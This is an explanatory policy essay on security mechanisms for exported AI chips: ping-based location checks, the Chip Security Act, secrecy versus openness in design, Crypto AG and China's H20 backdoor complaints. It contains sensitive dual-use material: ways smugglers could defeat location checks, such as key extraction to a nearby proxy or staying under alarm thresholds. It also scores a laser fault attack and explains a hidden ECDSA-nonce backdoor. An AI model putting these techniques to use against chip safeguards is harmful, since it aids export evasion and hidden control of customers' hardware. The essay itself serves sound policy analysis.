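# Secret or open design for AI chip security mechanisms: resisting smugglers and earning a rival state's trust

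## What a chip security mechanism does and whom it must satisfy

A chip security mechanism is a software, firmware or hardware feature, or a physical check, that shows whether someone has diverted an exported chip from its approved destination. The chips are the processors companies use to train and run artificial intelligence. Since 2022 the United States has restricted exports of the most advanced ones to China and other countries of concern, but smugglers have repeatedly got around the restrictions. Members of Congress therefore want exported chips to come with a mechanism that would expose smuggling. If rival states agreed to limit some kind of AI work, each might one day use a similar mechanism to check the other's compliance, which is known as mutual verification.

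These uses favour different choices about how much of the device's design to reveal. Keeping the design secret may slow down people who want to defeat the device. But a government asked to allow the same device into its own data centres has good reason to refuse one it cannot inspect.

### Timing a reply to bound a distance

Most of the policy debate concerns ping-based location verification, which limits how far a chip can be from a known place by timing its answer to a message. The method needs a landmark server, meaning a computer at a known location that sends the messages. It also needs a secret key inside the chip. With the key the chip can produce a digital signature, a number that only the key's holder can compute but that anyone with the matching public key can check. One round goes as follows:

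1. The landmark server picks a fresh random number, sends it to the chip as a challenge and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with its secret key and returns the signature.
3. The server stops the clock and checks the signature against the public key on file for that chip.
4. The server multiplies half the elapsed time by the speed of the signal. The result is the greatest distance at which the chip can be.

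Suppose the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds. Nothing travels faster than light, which covers about 300 km per millisecond, so the chip is within about 1,500 km of the server, half the distance light covers in that time. Light in optical fibre covers only about 200 km per millisecond, so if the signal went by fibre all the way, the limit shrinks to about 1,000 km.

If that server is in Singapore, a 10-millisecond reply rules out Shenzhen, which is about 2,600 km away, because a reply from there would take more than 17 milliseconds even at the full speed of light. Bangkok, at about 1,400 km, is harder to rule out. It is within the 1,500 km limit set by the speed of light and is excluded only by the 1,000 km limit, which assumes that the signal travels through fibre. A smuggler who could pay for a long microwave link, which carries signals at nearly the full speed of light, could get around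 that limit.

Winding cable routes, busy routers and the time the chip takes to sign its reply all lengthen the round trip. Each extra millisecond adds 150 km to the farthest distance at which the chip could be. A quick reply is strong evidence that the chip is near, but a slow one may only reflect a slow network, so a regulator would want servers close to the places where chips belong. Each server's timing places the chip within a circle around that server, and with several servers, the chip must be where all the circles overlap.

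Cheating is hard because a cheat can delay a reply but cannot make a signal arrive sooner than physics allows, and the random challenge stops anyone from preparing the reply in advance. Satellite navigation is easier to fool because a receiver works out its position from radio signals that somebody nearby can counterfeit. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, judges in *Location Verification for AI Chips* that delay-based checks would be much harder to falsify than GPS, though also much less precise. The obvious way to cheat is to extract the key from the chip and install it in an ordinary computer near the landmark server, which then answers promptly while the chip works somewhere else. The scheme therefore depends on how well the chip protects its key.

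Even a genuine reply locates a chip to within about 20 miles at best, according to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), as reported in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). A signal takes about a third of a millisecond to travel 20 miles of fibre and back. At that accuracy, a regulator cannot reliably tell neighbouring data centres apart. A chip's location also does not reveal who is using it, which matters when a customer in one country rents computing time in another.

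### The parts of a mechanism

The exchange of messages is only one component. A working system of this kind has six:

| Part | What it does | Where it sits |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol | Fixes which messages the server and the chip exchange, and in what order | Chip and server |
| Keys | Let one chip sign replies that no other chip could sign | Secret key in the chip, public key at the server |
| Firmware | Runs the protocol on the chip; the maker can usually update it | Chip |
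| Silicon | Stores the secret key and checks the firmware when the chip starts | Chip |
| Tamper protection | Makes physical interference hard (tamper resistance) or makes it leave visible traces (tamper evidence) | Chip and its packaging |
| Detection rules | Determine which late, missing or odd replies prompt an investigation | Server |

Engineers call the small part of the chip that holds the keys and checks the firmware its root of trust, because the chip's other security claims depend on it. One is attestation, a signed statement of the chip's identity and the firmware it is running. If an attacker can load altered firmware without the root of trust detecting it, the attestation cannot be trusted, even if its protocol is sound.

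Anyone who buys or steals a chip gets everything in the table except the server and its detection rules. They can probe the chip in a laboratory for months, and if they ruin it, they can buy another.

### What there is to keep secret

"Secrecy" in these devices can refer to four things. Nobody disputes that the keys must stay secret. Design secrecy means hiding how the mechanism works, from the circuit layout to the firmware source code. A regulator might also conceal which chips carry the mechanism, so that a smuggler cannot sort the risky chips from the safe ones. It might also conceal what triggers an alarm, much as a tax office does not disclose exactly which returns it will audit.

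The classic argument against relying on a secret design dates from 1883, when the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should not depend on the secrecy of the system, and that the system should be able to fall into enemy hands without harm. In its modern form, Kerckhoffs's principle is that a system should stay secure when an opponent knows everything about it except the key. Opponents can learn a design when armies lose equipment or clerks change sides. Replacing a compromised key takes minutes, whereas replacing every cipher machine in the field takes years. Security specialists call reliance on a secret design "security through obscurity", usually as a criticism.

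The principle does not require anyone to publish a design. A company can build a mechanism that would remain secure if its design were published, and then keep the design secret as an extra obstacle. But it cannot easily convince outsiders that the mechanism is that secure, since they have only the company's word for it.

Kerckhoffs's argument also fits chips imperfectly. He assumed that users could change the key at will, but a chip's key may be fixed in the silicon, and the opponent owns the chip. If every chip has its own key, extracting one key compromises only that chip, but a design flaw compromises every chip that shares it, and nobody can recall hardware that smugglers already have. Some engineers will see this as a reason to hide the design, and others as a reason to have as many friendly experts as possible look for flaws before the chips ship.

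### Smugglers and rival states

The people the mechanism is meant to catch have the chip in their possession and want to defeat the mechanism. They need a chip in a forbidden place to pass its checks, or to stop responding without anyone following up. How hard they will try depends on how much money is at stake. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites a Bloomberg report that smugglers moved more than 8,000 AI chips, worth $300 million, to Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company, or about $37,000 per chip. At that price, a bypass that cost $1,000 per chip would do little to deter smuggling, and a smuggling ring could afford to spend millions developing one that worked on every chip.

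A rival state worries instead about a backdoor, a hidden function that gives someone access or control the owner has not agreed to. In arms control, this state would be called the host, because its equipment is under examination, and its counterpart would be the inspector. A backdoor might copy data from a military laboratory or shut down the host's computing in a crisis. It might also produce false reports, either to accuse the host of a breach or, where both sides use the same device, to hide a breach by the state that designed it.

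American politicians have given some grounds for the worry about shutdowns. Representative Bill Foster, who cosponsors the main bill on chip tracking, intends to propose that operating advanced chips require a licence, which would be checked before a chip could connect. He told MIT Technology Review about the plan in November 2026, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Chinese regulators have already questioned Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, about possible backdoors.

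The problem is harder because the smugglers and the suspicious government are sometimes connected. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026), a study for the security research group C4ADS, traces likely routes by which restricted Nvidia chips reach Chinese users, including purchases by universities. It also covers transshipment through Southeast Asia and the ownership of an importer that has brought in $4.6 billion worth of chips. If an American designer showed a mechanism's plans to Beijing to earn its trust, the plans could reach engineers whose job was to defeat the mechanism on smuggled chips.

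### How much smuggling there is, and what location checks could do about it

In May 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". On 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it". ChinaTechNews.com quotes the two statements together in *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (2026).

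By then, prosecutors had brought some large cases. In March 2026 they announced the arrest of Yih-Shyan Liaw, a cofounder of the server maker Supermicro, over an alleged $2.5 billion scheme to route servers to China through a sham company in Southeast Asia. Fortune (2026) reported that Liaw has pleaded not guilty. The Justice Department said that in other cases law enforcement disrupted attempts to smuggle ten supercomputers and 50 Nvidia H200 chips.

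The total number of smuggled chips is much less certain. In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, an October 2026 interview with the CSET researcher Jacob Feldgoise, Tavenner cites an estimate that more than 450,000 advanced chips were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025. That would be enough for one or two leading AI supercomputers as of early 2026. Indictments and press investigations have exposed over ten schemes, which set a minimum, and statistical models estimate the rest. Feldgoise points out that the total depends heavily on the share that stays hidden. If half is hidden, the total is twice what investigators have seen, and if 90 percent is hidden, it is ten times as large.

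Smuggling is easy partly because a chip may pass through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches a user, and each sale is an opportunity to divert it. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces the export rules, relies on trade data, intelligence, tips and visits to buyers. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the bureau's resources as extremely constrained.

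*Tracking AI Chips*, published by CSET in September 2026, examines whether location checks would help. Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen compared physical inspections, inspections by mail and by video, inventory software and several kinds of geolocation. Only physical inspections and ping-based verification met all four of their criteria, which were that a method be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. They then simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare costs. Physical inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than pings in any of them.

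They cautiously endorse a ping-based system, expecting it to give investigators leads and make smuggling more expensive, at a feasible but "non-trivial" cost. Feldgoise says no one can know how much smuggling it would deter. They also think the debate has paid too little attention to the method's shortcomings. They would let companies try different approaches first and reserve physical inspections for following up leads.

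They also recommend that a third party certified by BIS run the landmark servers, to avoid conflicts of interest. That arrangement suits export enforcement, where it is the American regulator who needs convincing. A Chinese host would have little reason to trust a contractor that BIS had certified.

### The Chip Security Act

Congress has been working on a mandate since May 2025, when Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the *Chip Security Act* in the U.S. House. The bill would give the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on exported AI chips. It would also have the department study "methods to modify the functionality" of illicitly acquired chips, which is close to what a rival government fears.

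In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, of which Nvidia is a member, objected to the bill's tracking mandates as "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But according to Foster, as Newsroom America reports, Nvidia's representatives had reacted in private with "yeah, of course we can do this", though they put nothing in writing. The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, says working prototypes already run on Nvidia's H100 chips. The bill's sponsors concede, in a March 2026 letter published by Senator Cotton's office, that "no tool is foolproof".

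In June 2026 Huizenga offered a softer version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Under it, Commerce would report to Congress within 210 days and would have a year to require a mechanism that allows "reliable verification" of whether a chip has gone to a forbidden destination. Acceptable mechanisms would include pings through a trusted landmark server, periodic on-site audits, regular attestations (company statements, not chip signatures) by an American company that keeps secure control of the chips, and anything else that Commerce finds convincing. Commerce could choose different mechanisms for different regions and buyers.

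Stronger mechanisms could follow, but perhaps only about four years after enactment. Rehman (2026), a blogger who disclaims any legal expertise, calculates this in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* from a March committee version of the bill with nearly identical deadlines. The bill would let Commerce keep a record of where each exported chip is and who uses it. Rehman wants that record made compulsory because it could later help verify an arms control treaty.

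The June amendment drops the study of ways to modify illicitly acquired chips. It also states that nothing in it directs Commerce to require a kill switch, a geofence (a function that disables a chip outside a permitted area) or physical changes to hardware for location checks. A wary foreign buyer would find this assurance limited, because the amendment does not forbid a chip designer from building a kill switch.

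By December 2026 the act was on course to pass as part of the defence bill for 2027. In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) had listed it among three export-control measures bound for the Senate version. Beijing promptly denounced the package, as Chow reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (2026). On 3 December Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to add three such bills, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). Days later Senator Jim Banks said export-control legislation by several senators, including the act's Senate sponsor, Tom Cotton, was "baked into that bill" (IANS, *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now*, 2026). The House text of the defence bill is dated 8 December, and its wording on chips may differ from the June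 amendment's.

The June amendment does not require Commerce or the chip designers to publish how a mechanism works, or to hide it. Commerce must "prioritize mitigation of confidentiality and cybersecurity risk" for the later, stronger mechanisms, but that clause stands under the heading "Privacy and cybersecurity", which suggests that it concerns the chip user's data and not the mechanism's design. Commerce must also consult the public and outside experts, including academics. Its reports to Congress must be unclassified, though each may have a classified annex, and are to include an estimate of what it would cost to defeat the mechanisms at scale.

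## The case for keeping the design secret

Anyone who wants to defeat a chip security mechanism must first find out how it works. Attackers can read a published design, but they have to recover a secret one from the chips, by stripping them layer by layer under a microscope and recording how they respond to faults and odd inputs. The work is slow, needs skilled people and expensive equipment, and destroys chips. Chips smuggled to Russia through India were valued at about $37,000 each, and at that price, ruining thirty would cost $1.1 million.

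Flaws in the silicon of smuggled chips are permanent because nobody can recall the chips. Firmware is easier to change, but a smuggler has no reason to install an update that fixes the flaw he is exploiting. The landmark server can require an attestation that the chip runs the new firmware, unless the flaw lets the smuggler forge attestations. Outside experts may find flaws in a published design, but if they find them after the chips have shipped, smugglers can read about them too.

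The rules that trigger an investigation are easier to hide because they run only on the server. Suppose investigators act only when more than 5 percent of a buyer's chips stop responding. A smuggler who knows this threshold can divert 4 percent of every order. If the threshold is secret, he has to guess it, and he has no copy of the server to practise on.

Few people seem to have argued in public for hiding the design of AI chip security mechanisms in particular. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* (2025), a think tank's defence of the bill, argues instead that location pings can deter smugglers without being perfect, because a large data centre project would have to fake the location of many thousands of chips. It mentions with approval a prototype that a few engineers built in weeks from off-the-shelf software, which is far from a secret design.

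Engineers who spoke to the trade press made a similar argument. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*, Scott Best of the chip company Rambus says a smuggler could fool a chip that measures its distance from Google's servers by putting it in a private data centre and surrounding it with fake servers. Best proposes making the servers prove their identity cryptographically, which works even if the smuggler knows about it.

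The case for secrecy has to draw on related practice. Smartcard evaluators and weapons exporters both protect hardware that ends up in hostile hands, and both give weight to hiding how the protection works.

### Scoring a secret design

Bank cards and passports contain chips that hold secret keys, and a thief can take one home and attack it at leisure. Before certifying such a chip, a laboratory looks for ways to break it and scores the effort each attack would take. The method comes from the Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2024), which European certification bodies developed with help from the card industry. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, has published a version for the EU's certification scheme, *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), which had not yet been formally adopted when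 it was published.

The laboratory gives an attack points for the time, expertise, equipment and special test samples it needs, the number of chips it uses up, and how much the attacker must know about the design. It scores each factor once for "identification" (inventing the attack and showing that it works) and again for "exploitation" (repeating it on another chip from a written script). A chip gets no rating if the total is 15 or less. A total of 16 to 20 means it resists attackers of "Basic" potential, 21 to 24 "Enhanced-Basic", 25 to 30 "Moderate", and 31 or more "High". GlobalPlatform's May 2026 slides, *Attack Experts WG for CSVF* (2026), show the same bands in use.

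Points for knowledge of the design depend on how closely the developer guards the information that the attacker needs:

| Level | Who can get the information | Points in identification |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Anyone | 0 |
| Restricted | The developer, and companies that sign a non-disclosure agreement | 2 |
| Sensitive | Particular teams at the developer, and outsiders under a specific contract | 4 |
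| Critical | Teams with a strict need to know, working in physically secured premises | 6 |
| Critical+ | A few individuals; outsiders can normally review it only on the developer's premises | 9 |

These points normally count only once, because whoever invents the attack writes what they learned into the script. Showing the design to an authorised laboratory does not lower the score, so a developer can have experts check the design and still get credit for hiding it from attackers. Other schemes also score knowledge of the design, including PSA Certified (2025), which covers chip security, and the Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2023).

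In a hypothetical attack on an AI chip whose design is public, an expert fires a laser at the root of trust while it signs a challenge, then works out the secret key from the faulty signatures. Perfecting the method takes more than a month and between 10 and 29 chips. Afterwards, a competent technician with the expert's script can extract the key from another chip in a few days.

| Factor | Identification | Exploitation |
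|---|---|---|
| Time | More than a month: 5 | Less than a week: 4 |
| Expertise | Expert: 5 | Proficient: 2 |
| Knowledge of the design | Public: 0 | Public: 0 |
| Chips used | 10 to 29: 1 | Fewer than 10: 0 |
| Equipment | Specialised: 3 | Specialised: 4 |
| Total | 14 | 10 |

The total is 24, the top of the Enhanced-Basic range. If the attack needs design information that the maker holds at the Critical level, that adds 6 points, and the total of 30 raises the rating to Moderate. At Critical+, the total is 33 and the rating is High.

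Those totals assume that the attacker has to steal or buy the hidden information, but he might reverse-engineer the chip instead. That attack scores no points for inside knowledge, but it requires experts in two fields (7 points, up from 5) and a reverse-engineering workstation, which counts as "bespoke" equipment (5 points, up from 3), for a total of 28. A chip's rating depends on the lowest-scoring attack, so hiding the design adds 4 points here, however tightly the maker guards the plans. That still raises the rating to Moderate. If the original attack had scored 25, the same 4 points would not have raised the rating.

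How the maker assigns keys matters more. If every chip shared one master key, extracting it from one chip would compromise them all, and under the scheme's rules exploitation would earn no points. The published design would then score 14, too low for any rating, and keeping the design secret at the Critical level would raise the score only to 20, which is rated Basic.

The scale was designed for cheap cards and suits AI chips imperfectly. An attack that uses up 29 cards scores only one point for them, but 29 AI chips cost over $1 million. On the other hand, "bespoke" equipment starts at €200,000, which would deter a card thief but is roughly the price of six smuggled AI chips. An attacker might also save money by practising on a cheaper product with the same root of trust. ENISA tells laboratories to look out for such "sibling products".

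### Weapons built for export

American weapons reach foreign hands through sales, theft and loss in battle, and an opponent who takes one apart may learn to copy or counter it. In 1999 the Defense Department adopted a policy of building "anti-tamper" protection into its weapons, according to *Defense Acquisitions* (2008), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. A 2004 GAO report warned that such reverse engineering could shorten a weapon's expected combat life.

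The current directive, the Department of Defense's *Anti-Tamper (AT)* (2015), defines anti-tamper as engineering meant to "prevent or delay exploitation" of the critical technology in a weapon. One aim is to stop an opponent from altering a system after reverse-engineering it, which is close to what a smuggler would do to a chip. The policy covers every export of weapons containing such technology, including government and commercial sales. The Secretary of the Air Force, who runs the department's anti-tamper programme, must confirm before export that a weapon meets the requirements. Each service must also arrange for the protection to be evaluated independently of the weapon's own programme.

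The US government tells foreign buyers little about the anti-tamper technology in the weapons it sells them. In *Anti-Tamper Policy Compliance*, the Defense Security Cooperation Agency, which manages arms sales, announced that the government "reserves the right" to include such technology and that every offer of equipment would carry a note about it. Because the note appears in every offer, a buyer cannot tell from it which weapons contain anti-tamper measures.

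It is less clear how much of this is formally classified. The directive requires the Air Force secretary to maintain classification guidance for anti-tamper work, under the direction of the office that oversees the department's most tightly restricted programmes, but it does not list what that guidance classifies. Some details of a protective measure may be classified and others merely unpublished.

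The policy is good evidence that people responsible for exported hardware think hidden protection is worth paying for, but weaker evidence that the protection works, because none of these documents gives a figure for how long it has delayed anyone. Also, most arms buyers are friendly governments, which, unlike a rival state, want the equipment enough to accept sealed components inside it.

### When attackers can learn by trying

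In *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, Swire (2001) argues that soldiers rely on secrecy while computer security experts distrust it because the value of hiding a defence depends on how often attackers can try and what they learn each time. A pit covered with leaves may catch the first intruder, but his friends hear the crash and walk around it next time. An intruder can pass a hidden camera many times, however, without learning that it is there. Secrecy therefore works best against a first attack, or against attackers who learn little from their attempts and cannot pass on what they learn.

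In a 2004 article Swire added the defenders' side. Disclosure may help attackers by pointing out weaknesses, but it may also help defenders by showing more people what needs fixing. Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* lists Swire's names for the four combinations:

| | Disclosure helps defenders little | Disclosure helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Disclosure helps attackers little** | Public domain | Open source |
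| **Disclosure helps attackers a lot** | Military | Information sharing |

Smugglers can attack a chip repeatedly, which weakens the case for secrecy. Swire imagines a program with many traps that freeze it permanently if a hacker opens the wrong part. A hacker with only one copy can't risk experimenting, but with many copies he can trigger the traps one by one until he has found them all. Dave Aitel (2004), a security researcher, replied to Swire on the Full Disclosure mailing list that one copy is enough, because whoever controls the machine can always return the program to its starting state.

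Traps work better in chips than in software. An attacker who triggers a trap in software can restore an earlier state and try again, but if a chip erases its key when it detects tampering, he can't restore it, and each mistake costs him another $37,000. Traps still protect a chip less well than a fort, because an attacker can buy many copies of the chip and experiment on them in private.

How much defenders gain from disclosing the design depends on when they disclose it. If outsiders find a flaw in the silicon before production begins, the maker has a chance to correct it. Once smugglers have the chips, finding the same flaw mostly helps the smugglers, and the chip falls into Swire's military category. A supporter of secrecy could accept this and still want outside experts to see the design early, under a confidentiality agreement.

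The alarm rules, like a hidden camera, are hard for an attacker to learn about by testing. A smuggler can divert a few chips and wait to see whether investigators come, but this is slow and he can conclude little from it, since investigators may be watching and waiting to act. Shostack (2004), in *Swire on Disclosure*, warns that defenders find it hard to estimate how much attackers learn and make bad decisions when they underestimate it. Swire agreed, but replied that surveillance was the one clear case in which everything depends on secrecy.

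Publishing evidence gathered by a secret mechanism can expose the mechanism. If an indictment explains how investigators traced a shipment, other smugglers can learn what to avoid. Swire recounts that British intelligence faced the same problem in the First World War, when it decoded a German telegram offering Mexico an alliance against the United States. To use the telegram without revealing that they could read German codes, the British made it look as though someone in the Mexican government had leaked it. A regulator that has to prove its case in open court has less room to disguise how it got its evidence.

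The regulator can, however, change its alarm rules afterwards. *Security by Obscurity*, a post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP), argues against Swire that the important question is which secrets to rely on. Keys are easier to change than designs, and their owners can calculate how long an opponent would need to guess one. The military also depends on other kinds of secrets, such as a troopship's route, because it has no alternative. Alarm rules resemble the route, and a regulator could set new ones every month, which it cannot do with a chip's circuits.

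No one can calculate how long a hidden circuit will stay hidden. The theoretical paper *Gaming Security by Obscurity* proposes a way to make programs provably hard to work out, much as modern ciphers rely on problems that are hard to compute, but presents this as a goal for research.

A chip designer may refuse to publish its design because it is worried about competitors, so its refusal is not much evidence that secrecy keeps smugglers out. Swire's 2006 sequel, as summarised in Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons*, separates the effect of disclosure on security from its effect on competition.

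### What delay is worth

The standard objection to secrecy is that attackers need to work out a hidden design only once, because whoever succeeds can pass the method on to others. Smartcard evaluators build this into their scoring by assuming that the inventor of an attack shares everything with the people who exploit it. ENISA calls that the worst case and notes that it may not hold when attackers are after profit and would have to share with rival criminal organisations. A smuggling ring that has spent millions on a bypass has good reason to keep it to itself, or at least to charge for it, though a government that wanted the chips could give the method away.

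Even after smugglers learn how to bypass the mechanism, applying the bypass to many chips may take a long time. If the bypass is software, they can copy it at no cost. If it is the laser attack described above and takes a day per chip, one workstation would need 22 years to get through the 8,000 chips that went to Russia. Twenty-two workstations could finish in a year and would cost €4.4 million at the scale's top price for specialised equipment, while the chips were worth $300 million. Smugglers would have to repeat the attack because each chip has its own physically protected key, and this would remain true if the design were public.

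Secrecy delays the first successful attack. Its defenders can admit that determined attackers will eventually work out the design, because a defence that is certain to fail can still last long enough. The Department of Defense's *What Is Anti Tamper* describes the benefit as added "longevity" for the protected technology. Under the smartcard method, an attack is "not practical" if it takes longer than would be useful to the attacker. An attack that needs a week to extract a card's key is useless if the bank cancels lost cards within days, but one that takes a year may still be useful if the whole system shares the key. When evaluators need a general figure, they use three to five years, about the time before a new generation of cards replaces the old.

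AI chips lose value as better ones appear, so delaying a bypass of their security by even a few months may matter a good deal. Suppose, for illustration, that a generation of chips is worth smuggling for three years and that hiding the design adds nine months to the work of building a bypass. For a quarter of that period, smugglers would have to run diverted chips that fail their security checks, which would give investigators leads. The gain shrinks if attackers can get the first chips on the day they go on sale, or if someone leaks the design.

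Secrecy delays attackers, but the maker has to renew that delay with each chip generation. If it reuses the same root of trust, most of the delay is lost, because attackers can start on the new chip with the tools that worked on the old one.

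## The case for a design that a rival state can inspect

A state that lets an American-designed device into its data centres needs to know that the device does what its maker says and nothing else. Testing can show that the device answers challenges correctly, but not that it has no other function, because testers see only its responses to the inputs they try.

Suppose a chip shuts down when it receives one particular 128-bit number. There are about 3 × 10³⁸ possible numbers, so a laboratory testing a billion every second would need about 10²² years to try them all. Until the chip receives the right number, it behaves exactly like a chip without the shutdown mechanism.

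Other backdoors need no trigger at all. In ping-based verification the chip signs each challenge, and in ECDSA, a widely used signature method, it picks a fresh random number *k* each time. The signature consists of two numbers, *r* and *s*. The chip computes *r* from *k* by a calculation that nobody knows how to reverse, and then computes

*s* = (*h* + *x*·*r*) / *k*

where *h* is a digest of the message, *x* is the secret key and all arithmetic is modulo a fixed prime. The server sees *r*, *s* and *h*. Anyone who also knows *k* can rearrange the equation and get the key: *x* = (*s*·*k* − *h*) / *r*. If the chip secretly derives *k* from a formula that its designer knows, the designer can extract the key from a single reply and then forge replies that seem to put the chip somewhere it has never been. To everyone else the signatures look perfectly ordinary. Gustavus Simmons, a mathematician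 at Sandia National Laboratories, described hidden channels of this general kind in the 1980s.

The maker knows more about its chip than a tester does, but its assurances may be unreliable. It has to obey its own government, and some American surveillance orders forbid the recipient to reveal them. It also wants to sell chips. And its spokesmen may sincerely deny a hidden function that only a few people in the company know about.

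### Crypto AG

The Swiss company Crypto AG sold cipher machines to more than 120 governments. In February 2020 Greg Miller, working with German and Swiss broadcasters, reported in the Washington Post that the CIA and West Germany's intelligence service, the BND, had secretly bought the company in 1970 for $5.75 million. The BND sold its share in the early 1990s, and the CIA remained an owner until 2018.

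According to Miller, who drew on the CIA's internal history of the operation, Crypto AG made secure machines for friendly governments and weakened ones for everyone else. The weakness was in the algorithm. The weakened machines' output looked random enough to satisfy a customer, but codebreakers who knew the flaw could sometimes decrypt messages in seconds that would otherwise have taken months.

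Most of Crypto AG's staff did not know about the scheme. In 1977 the chief executive fired an engineer after the NSA, the American signals intelligence agency, complained that it could no longer read Syria's diplomatic messages. Iran arrested a Crypto AG salesman, Hans Buehler, in 1992 and held him for nine months, though he knew nothing about the scheme. His customers could not have relied on any assurance he gave them, even though he would have given it honestly.

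After the Falklands war of 1982, Argentina suspected that its encryption machines had exposed its messages. It questioned the company, which sent a mathematician to Buenos Aires. He blamed an outdated speech scrambler and told the Argentines that their main cipher machine was unbreakable, and they kept buying the company's machines.

The Soviet Union and China never bought from the company, because they suspected it had ties to the West. They were right, and a Chinese official deciding today whether to trust a sealed American device could cite that example.

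### The H20 dispute

China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, has already put the question to Nvidia. Nvidia designed its H20 chip to stay within American export limits, but the Trump administration blocked its sale to China in April 2025 and lifted the block in July. The regulator summoned Nvidia about two weeks later, on 31 July.

Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) gives the regulator's statement in English. The regulator said that US lawmakers had called for exported chips to carry "tracking and location" features, and that American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's tracking and "remote shutdown" technologies were already mature. It required Nvidia to explain the risks from "vulnerabilities and backdoors" in the H20 and submit "relevant supporting materials". The statement did not list any documents, describe a particular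 flaw or define a satisfactory answer.

Beijing also did not name a bill. Geopolitechs thinks it meant the Chip Security Act, introduced that May, and also points to the White House's AI Action Plan, published the week before the summons, which recommended exploring "new and existing location verification features". The claim about American experts may go back to Representative Foster. Before the bill appeared, he told Reuters that much of the technology for tracking chips was already built into Nvidia's products, and independent experts interviewed by Reuters agreed. He was also already planning his licence requirement for operating chips. Whatever its motives, Beijing had some basis for saying that Americans wanted to track chips and switch them off.

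A summons is not a penalty under Chinese law, and any fines that followed would have been small for Nvidia, at most 500,000 yuan (about $70,000). The larger threat was a formal cybersecurity review. The American memory chip maker Micron failed such a review in May 2023, seven weeks after it began, and some operators of critical infrastructure had to remove its products.

Nvidia denied the charge at once, telling the Associated Press that its chips have no backdoors "that would give anyone a remote way to access or control them" (Tang, 2025, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops*). In August it published a longer answer in English and Chinese, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. There it argued that any built-in kill switch would be "a gift to hackers", recalled the failure of the Clipper chip, an American encryption chip of the 1990s with built-in government access,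 and contrasted hardwired controls with optional software that the customer controls. It also said that product security requires "independent validation", but it did not name anyone who had validated the H20 or offer to show the design to the regulator or anyone else.

In December 2025 Reuters reported that Nvidia had built optional software that could tell which country a chip was in, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips*. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that rent out AI computing) outside the United States to adopt its Fleet Intelligence software, which Faisal says can track processors for US government audits. This does not make the 2025 denial false, since customers know about the software and it is not hidden in the hardware, but it shows that a denial about a current product offers little assurance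 about later ones.

Chinese pressure continued after Nvidia's first denial. On 1 August 2025 a commentary from People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, demanded "convincing security proofs" (Reuters, *China state media says Nvidia must provide 'security proofs' to regain trust*). Another state-media account, Yuyuan Tantian, claimed that a hardware backdoor could shut down Nvidia's H20 chips remotely (The Express Tribune, *Nvidia H20 chips 'unsafe for China', says Chinese state media*). By 12 August authorities had sent notices to a range of firms discouraging them from using the H20, most strongly for government and national security work, according to people familiar with the matter (Bloomberg Government, *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot*, 2025). The Wall Street Journal's *China Reconsiders U.S. AI Processors* reported that Nvidia's processors had to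 undergo a security review and that officials were meanwhile urging AI companies to buy Chinese chips.

In January 2026 the United States cleared the H200, a much more powerful chip, for sale to China. Chinese customs officials then told their agents that the chip was not permitted to enter the country, and other officials told technology companies not to buy it unless necessary. A source quoted in The Standard's *China's customs agents told Nvidia's H200 chips are not permitted* said the wording was so severe that it was "basically a ban for now". Chinese companies had by then ordered more than two million H200s, according to LexisNexis. Faisal reports that by December 2026 Nvidia had stopped selling licensed H200s and had told investors to expect no revenue from China, though it had sold $2.4 billion of less advanced chips there in the previous quarter.

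### Fear or leverage

Many observers read the complaint as a bargaining move or as help for Chinese chipmakers, and a good deal of evidence supports them. On 15 July 2025 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said that Washington wanted China to keep using its fourth-best AI chip. According to a Financial Times report relayed in Engadget's *China reportedly discouraged purchase of NVIDIA AI chips*, senior Chinese officials found this "insulting", and three agencies pushed companies harder to switch to domestic chips. Notebookcheck adds that within a week the internet regulator had told firms such as ByteDance and Alibaba to halt new H20 orders on security grounds.

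The People's Daily commentary also looks more like a pressure tactic than a considered verdict. A young editor, who signed off as "your Party newspaper commentary guy", posted it with a video on the messaging app WeChat. China Media Project, which studies Chinese state media, points out that it never appeared in the printed newspaper, where a commentary speaks for the leadership.

But some of the evidence fits a real fear of backdoors. On 21 July, ten days before the summons, China's Ministry of State Security warned that foreign chips might contain backdoors and suggested that people in key confidential posts use domestic chips. The August notices were strictest about government work, where a backdoor would do the most harm. Officials who fear backdoors may still time their complaints to suit the trade talks, so both explanations can be true.

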